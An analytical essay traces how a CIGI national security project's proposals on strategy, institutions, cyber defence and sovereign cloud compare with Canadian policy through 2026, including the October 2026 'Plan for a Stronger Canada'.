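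CIGI's events probably gave it better access to officials than its publications did. Shull later said that CIGI had held public talks with the heads of both main intelligence agencies, the chief of the defence staff, the public safety minister, and both Rigby and Thomas while each was NSIA. Shull and Wark also presented the main report on the Canadian Global Affairs Institute's podcast in January 2022, two months after Shull's conference talk. The podcast and the talk may have brought the report new readers, but there is no way to tell whether any worked in the government.

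### Testimony on cyber defence

Parliament offers clearer evidence of influence, because the record shows both what witnesses proposed and what members of Parliament adopted. Shull and Wark were among the 17 witnesses who spoke to the defence committee in February and March 2023 about cyber security and cyber warfare. The House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence's *The Cyber Defence of Canada*, published later that year, has 37 recommendations. Four are close to what the two men had asked for:

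| Witness | Proposal | Committee's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Shull | A yearly forum on cyber security for governments, companies, Indigenous communities and others | A permanent forum where companies and officials exchange information |
| Shull | A tax credit for companies that invest in cyber security | Incentives for companies, possibly including tax credits |
| Shull | A legal framework for cyber attacks, covering attribution, response and liability | Continuous updates to a framework covering the same three subjects |
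| Wark | Treating cyber attacks on critical infrastructure as a war crime | Changes to international law to make state-sponsored cyber warfare a war crime |

The wording suggests that the committee borrowed directly from Shull at least twice. He had asked for a "multistakeholder platform for collaboration and engagement on cybersecurity issues", and the first recommendation repeats the phrase. The recommendation on a legal framework repeats his list of attribution, response and liability. Wark had spoken of attacks on critical infrastructure, such as Russia's against Ukraine's power supply. The committee went further, and its recommendation covers all state-sponsored cyber warfare, which could include operations against purely military targets.

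Other witnesses had similar ideas. The head of CADSI also asked for a regular forum and described the British exchange programme that the committee took as its model. A BlackBerry executive wanted incentives for small firms to protect themselves.

The committee did not cite the CIGI project, so its report reflects Shull and Wark's testimony more than their own report. A few of its recommendations are close to those of Araya and Mavinkurve. For instance, the committee wanted the government to treat space-based systems as critical infrastructure and to check the security of outside networks that hold government data, but it did not propose a sovereign cloud.

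Most of the discussion of AI came from other witnesses. Marcus Kolga of the Macdonald-Laurier Institute warned about faked videos, and Thomas Keenan, a professor at the University of Calgary, wanted a policy to limit how the military uses AI. The House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence did not recommend such a policy, but it proposed a joint parliamentary committee on cyber security, information warfare and AI, which would have given members a regular place to discuss the subject.

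### What Shull and Wark have said since

In June 2025 Shull and Rigby appeared together on the Canadian Global Affairs Institute's podcast. When the host asked which country Canada should learn from, Shull mentioned Britain, then said Canada didn't need any more "glossy, high minded reports" because it already knew what to do.

Shull, one of the project's directors, first wanted a new strategy to replace the one from 2004, which was long out of date. He also asked for credible deterrence, quicker security clearances, institutions suited to their work, and a law to protect critical cyber systems. An earlier cyber bill had failed over a numbering error. He used Huawei as an example of a problem that belonged to several departments at once. His short list of priorities left out the project's technology proposals, and he did not mention AI, data or a sovereign cloud.

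Shull had also moved closer to the Ottawa definition of national security. He now described it as a matter of people, territory, democratic institutions, prosperity and sovereignty, omitting the "social fabric and values" and "our interests" of 2021. He was summarizing aloud, so he may not have meant to revise the wording.

Both men wanted to close the gap in foreign intelligence that Fyffe had described. Rigby had recently argued for a new agency to run human sources abroad, though he would also accept wider powers for the Canadian Security Intelligence Service. Shull wanted whichever option was fastest and cheapest.

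Wark's public writing turned to the United States in 2025. In *How to Save Canada*, an essay for CIGI's newsletter, he argued that the threat to Canada no longer came only from distant authoritarian states, because Trump and his advisers were talking about annexing it. The 2021 list of threats had treated the rise of China as the central geopolitical danger. Fyffe had planned for American politics to interrupt the flow of intelligence, but not for an American president to threaten Canada's independence.

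According to The Canadian Press, Trudeau's government said in April 2024 that it would publish a national security strategy every four years. In June 2025, Shull was still waiting for the first one. That December, the Trump administration published a new American strategy. In *Canada should craft its own national-security policy*, Wark (2025) criticized the American strategy as a retreat from global leadership and from any principled foreign policy.

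## Canadian policy since 2023 measured against the proposals

Since 2023 the federal government has set up a National Security Council, amended the law governing the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and, on 29 October 2026, published a national security strategy called *The Plan for a Stronger Canada*. Shull and Wark had asked for versions of all three. The government has also funded computing power and defence technology, as Araya and Mavinkurve wanted, but has not decided what makes a cloud service or a company Canadian.

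The table compares the main proposals with events up to early December 2026. The Ottawa task force, business groups and officials wanted many of the same changes, so a match does not prove that CIGI caused the change.

| Proposal | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A published national security strategy | *The Plan for a Stronger Canada*, October 2026 | Adopted |
| A review of capabilities and laws beforehand | Officials drafted the strategy largely in private | Unclear |
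| A cabinet committee under the prime minister | National Security Council, 2023 | Adopted |
| A legal basis for the NSIA's coordinating role | The prime minister still decides the post's duties | Not adopted |
| A modern statute for the Canadian Security Intelligence Service | Amendments in 2024, with no general power to gather foreign intelligence abroad | Adopted in part |
| An independent foreign policy strategy | Publication expected in December 2026 | Unclear |
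| A sovereign cloud | A federal initiative, and public money for AI computing | Adopted in part |
| More federal purchases from Canadian technology firms | A 70 per cent target for defence purchases | Adopted in part |
| A research agency modelled on DARPA | A promised agency for military research | Adopted in part |
| Cloud services as critical infrastructure | A place in the strategy, but not in the 2025 cyber security bill as introduced | Unclear |

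### The council, the adviser and the 2024 law

Trudeau set up the National Security Council in July 2023 as a cabinet committee and chaired it himself. Fyffe had also used the name for a cabinet committee. Ministers no longer had to wait for an emergency to convene the incident response group. According to the Government of Canada, the NSIA acts as the council's secretary.

CIGI has its best claim to influence in the creation of the council. Thomas's memo described the proposed committee favourably, and she must have sent it before the council existed, because Janice Charette, who received a copy, retired in June 2023. But the memo also credited the Ottawa task force, and no public document links it to Trudeau's decision. Cabinet discussions are secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the council looks ahead, as Wark hoped it would.

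The NSIA's authority still comes from the prime minister. In November 2024, Trudeau set out the duties of Nathalie Drouin, Thomas's successor, in the Government of Canada's *Mandate Letter of the National Security and Intelligence Advisor*. In March 2026, Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, reorganized the senior ranks of the Privy Council Office, and the post briefly seemed to have disappeared. The office then explained that David Morrison would hold the post along with another job. Bronskill (2026) reported that the office had not yet said whether Morrison would be the council's secretary, lead work on the new strategy or set intelligence priorities.

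That confusion supports the case for a statute, which would have settled most of those questions. Drouin left for the embassy in Paris after about two years as NSIA, well short of the five-year term Fyffe had suggested. In the same reorganization, Carney made Dominic Rochon, then the government's chief information officer, a deputy secretary for national security and intelligence. The move brought technical experience closer to security policy but did not give the federal chief technology officer the wider powers Araya and Mavinkurve wanted.

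Parliament amended the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's statute in June 2024 through the Countering Foreign Interference Act. The service can now share more information with companies, universities and other governments to help them protect themselves, as the Business Council of Canada had asked. The amendments also let officers in Canada collect some foreign intelligence stored abroad. They did not create the general power to collect foreign intelligence overseas that Fyffe had proposed, and Shull and Rigby were still asking for a similar power a year later.

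Evidence of Chinese interference in Canadian elections, and the public inquiry that followed, put far more pressure on Parliament than a think tank could.

### The draft that events overtook

Trudeau told Drouin to consult Canadians across the country and deliver a new strategy in 2025 that would bring security, defence and diplomacy into one framework. On 20 March 2025, less than a week after Carney took office, John Hannaford, the head of the public service, warned him that many of the draft's assumptions were "no longer valid". Donald Trump had imposed tariffs on Canadian goods and was threatening to make Canada an American state.

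CFJC Today's *Shifting global picture disrupted Canada’s national security strategy update* (2025) described the memo, which the government released with heavy redactions. A Privy Council Office spokesman would not disclose which assumptions had failed. The most likely one is that the United States would remain a dependable ally, but the released text does not confirm this.

Wark suspected that officials wanted a meaningful statement of Canada's interests but feared angering the Trump administration during trade talks. He expected the strategy to remain unpublished for the time being because there was "zero political gain" in releasing it. Rigby thought the tension with Washington made a strategy more necessary. He also said officials had long disliked the idea of working hard on a document that might be out of date in six months.

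The delay lasted another year, and the trade war was getting worse when Carney published the strategy.

### *The Plan for a Stronger Canada*

The Privy Council Office's *The Plan for a Stronger Canada* (2026) is 13 pages long. Its main aims are national resilience and "strategic autonomy", which roughly means Canada's ability to make its own choices under pressure from other countries. Lagassé (2026), in *Defence in the National Security Plan*, observed that both terms lack a definition and thought the government had left them open so that each policy area could adapt them.

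To gain this autonomy, the government wants to build eight "strategic capabilities", and it lists emerging technologies first. The others are defence, energy, transportation, food security, critical minerals, medicines and biotechnology, and financial systems for payments and investment.

A footnote lists emerging technologies as including cloud and AI computing power, quantum computing, space-based communications and navigation, semiconductors and telecommunications. Most of these were in report No. 9 in some form. Computing power, which was in a footnote in that report, is now at the top of a national list. Data has no entry of its own among the eight, although the government included data storage among the things Canada needs access to. The government is planning for the equipment that holds data but has not taken up the idea of data as a national asset.

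In the news release *Prime Minister Carney launches The Plan for a Stronger Canada* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the government justified the strategy by arguing that the line between economic and national security had disappeared, and that a country could no longer protect itself just by producing its own food and fuel and defending its territory. Carney wrote in the strategy that Canada's deep integration with other countries, once a strength, had become a vulnerability. A senior official gave another reason, that businesses and universities needed to know more about the threats they faced (Trinh, *New national security strategy calls for worst-case scenario preparations including 'war'*, 2026).

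The government will update the strategy at least every four years, according to Xinhua's *Canada unveils first national security strategy in over 20 years* (2026). This would meet Fyffe's request for regular reviews if later governments keep the promise. The schedule is slightly more frequent than the five-year cycle Rigby and Juneau proposed.

### How the scope compares with CIGI's

The Privy Council Office made the phrase "our interests" in CIGI's definition more specific by listing five national interests: sovereignty, a prosperous economy, a cooperative but "clear-eyed" relationship with the United States, international stability, and a society based on values. The list doesn't set a threshold of severity, as CIGI's definition does with the word "major". Because the eight capabilities include food, payments and transportation, officials could connect almost any large industry to national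 security.

The threats are also close to those in the 2021 report. The government mentioned great power rivalries, authoritarian aggression, frontier AI (the most capable AI models), climate change and pandemics. Economic security, the other threat in CIGI's report, now comes first among the policy areas. However, Shull and Wark put the rise of China at the centre of their geopolitical threat, while Trinh noted that the United States is the only foreign country the strategy names.

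The proposals and the new strategy differ most in how much attention they give each threat. CIGI devoted one thematic report to climate change and another to health security. Lloyd Axworthy, a former foreign minister who promoted the idea of human security, counted one mention each of climate change and pandemics in the new strategy. Axworthy (2026), in *Fortress Canada is Not Security Policy*, complained that the government planned for vaccine supplies and better intelligence at home but not for working with other countries to reduce these dangers. He found nothing in the strategy on arms control or peacekeeping, and no reference by name to the United Nations or the World Health Organization.

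Axworthy also criticized the government for leaving out the danger that AI poses to humanity. He overstated this point, since frontier AI does appear once, in the same sentence as climate change and pandemics, but that single mention is not a plan. He acknowledged that Canada had recently signed a declaration in support of the United Nations and defended the International Criminal Court against American sanctions, but complained that the government had left such work out of its idea of security.

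Carney's government believes that international rules can no longer substitute for Canada's own strength. That view is reasonable for tariffs or semiconductors but weaker for pandemics, because even a country with plenty of vaccine benefits from learning early about an outbreak abroad.

Roach's worry about peaceful protest also remains. The government promised to defend freedom of expression and peaceful assembly, but the dangers it named were foreign states, radicalization and organized crime. Roach was more concerned about Canada's own agencies watching protesters, and the promise doesn't limit what those agencies may do.

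Wark commented mainly on the promise to prepare for "all contingencies up to and including war". Carney had recently told *The New York Times* that he had studied the small risk of an American military attack on Canada. Wark thought the wording more likely referred to a war between NATO and Russia, which could begin with a conventional attack or a mixture of military force, cyber attacks, disinformation and economic pressure.

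### Five policies to follow

The strategy is a framework for five more detailed policies on economic security, foreign policy, defence, public safety and intelligence. The government planned to publish the foreign policy within about a month and the others over the following months, according to Eye on the Arctic's *Carney government’s national security strategy features focus on safeguarding economy* (2026). The government also promised to propose within a year how to modernize security law, but didn't say what the proposals would cover. It promised a meeting with provincial and territorial leaders as well, probably in 2027.

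The foreign policy was still unpublished on 4 December. In *Canada to unveil new foreign policy next week*, Kapelos (2026) reported that the government expected to release it the following Wednesday, and that it would be more comprehensive than the national security strategy, which critics had found short on detail. It would be Canada's first comprehensive foreign policy since 2005. Momani had called for an independent foreign policy strategy in the CIGI series. The government goes beyond that proposal in one respect, because it also wants diplomats to promote Canadian commerce.

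A short framework with little detail is less likely to go out of date within six months, which was the fear Rigby described, but it also gives Parliament little with which to measure progress. The strategy includes no new money. Lagassé considered that proper because governments allocate money through budgets, but he expected the defence policy to be much more specific about costs and equipment.

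### Sovereign cloud and AI

Ottawa began spending on domestic AI computing before it had a security strategy. In December 2024, Trudeau's government announced up to $2 billion for private data centres, a public supercomputer and help for smaller companies that need computing time. Carney's government added the Sovereign Cloud Initiative. These programmes would provide some of the Canadian capacity that Araya and Mavinkurve wanted, but much of the money is meant to help AI companies grow rather than to keep hospitals running during a digital blockade.

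An early award showed how hard it is to decide what counts as Canadian. The government offered up to $240 million to Cohere, a Toronto AI company that planned to use a new Ontario data centre run by CoreWeave, an American firm. Cohere and the data centre would be in Canada, but American authorities could still have power over CoreWeave.

da Mota (2026), in *Canada’s National Security Framework Will Live or Die*, a commentary for the Canadian Shield Institute, argued that the government had listed cloud and AI computing as strategic capabilities without explaining what sovereignty over them would mean. Da Mota regarded the strategy as a summary of existing policy and did not expect Canada to build everything itself. But the government would need a firm rule on which companies count as Canadian, and da Mota would exclude any with a foreign parent that owns a majority.

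Such a rule would be easy to apply and would exclude the Canadian subsidiaries of Amazon and Microsoft. It would still admit Canadian telecommunications companies exposed to the CLOUD Act, so the government may also need a rule about who holds the encryption keys. Araya and Mavinkurve used "sovereignty" in several senses in 2021. Five years later, with far more money at stake, federal policy has the same problem.

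The national AI strategy of June 2026, *AI for All*, did not solve this problem. Eom (2026), in *AI for All, Security for Whom?*, found that the strategy mentioned trust, sovereignty and protection on nearly every page, but judged it to be an industrial strategy. Its large commitments went to computing power, skilled workers and Canadian companies, all of which could make Canada less dependent on foreign suppliers. They would do less about the dangers of AI itself, such as a model that helps someone attack a power grid, and more computing power could increase those dangers.

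The rules for the government's own use of AI have changed less. The Treasury Board extended the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2023 to cover decisions about public servants, but kept the exemption for national security systems that Araya and Mavinkurve had noted.

### Defence purchases and research

The government released its defence industrial strategy on 17 February 2026, eight months before the national security strategy that might have guided it. BLG's *Canada’s Defence Industrial Strategy* (2026) summarized the approach as "Build-Partner-Buy", meaning that Canada will build equipment at home where it has the capacity or a strong need for control, and otherwise work with allies or buy abroad. The government wants Canadian firms to receive 70 per cent of defence acquisitions within a decade, according to Mondaq's *Canada’s Defence Industrial Strategy*.

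That would be a large increase from the Canadian share of about 40 per cent that Araya and Mavinkurve gave, if the figures are comparable. But the target covers all defence acquisitions. The government could reach it by buying Canadian ships and armoured vehicles while still relying on foreign suppliers for nearly all of its network security, the area where the 2021 report found the greatest dependence. A separate target for cloud and cyber security would be a better test of the project's proposal. The result will also depend on whether a foreign company's Canadian subsidiary counts as Canadian.

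Rigby welcomed the strategy as overdue but thought it heavily emphasized economic development. He asked for a coherent policy to guide the choice of "sovereign capabilities", according to McGill University's summary of his comments, *Vincent Rigby on Canada’s Defence Industrial Strategy* (2026). The February document listed ten of these capabilities for defence supply chains, and the October strategy lists eight for the whole country, so officials now have to reconcile the two lists.

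CARPA, the research agency that the Liberals promised in 2021, never opened under that name. The 2022 budget instead proposed an agency for business innovation, and in 2025 the Liberals promised BOREALIS, which would support research with military uses. Policy Magazine's *Canada's Defence Industrial Strategy Needs a National Security Strategy* compared BOREALIS to DARPA, but said details were still pending after the defence industrial strategy came out. BOREALIS is closer to DARPA than the proposed business innovation agency was. Araya and Mavinkurve wanted early research in a few promising fields, including civilian ones, and a military agency might overlook some of these fields.

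### Cyber security and foreign buyers

The national cyber security strategy of February 2025 created the Canadian Cyber Defence Collective, through which governments and companies work together on cyber threats. The collective resembles the forum that Shull and others proposed to the defence committee in 2023.

In June 2025 Carney's government introduced Bill C-8 to replace the cyber bill that had failed over a numbering error. The bill would require operators in banking, telecommunications, energy and transport to protect their systems and report attacks. It had reached a Senate committee by 4 May 2026, when the Intelligence Commissioner was due to testify, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Appearance before the Standing Senate Committee on National Security* (2026). As introduced, its list of vital services did not include cloud or data-sharing services, though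 cabinet could add them. Unlike report No. 9, the bill proposed real duties for the industries on its list.

The government has also changed how it handles foreign acquisitions, such as the sale of the forty-person firm in the earlier example, whose AI reads medical scans. Amendments to the Investment Canada Act in March 2024 let the government require notice of some deals in sensitive industries before they close. The Sensitive Technology List of February 2025 includes AI, so the firm's work would attract attention. Its hospital records would too, because the government added sensitive personal data to its guidelines for reviewing investments in March 2021, nine months before CIGI's main report. Officials would probably hear about the sale sooner than in 2021, but they would still have to judge whether the sale of such a small company could do enough damage to justify blocking it.
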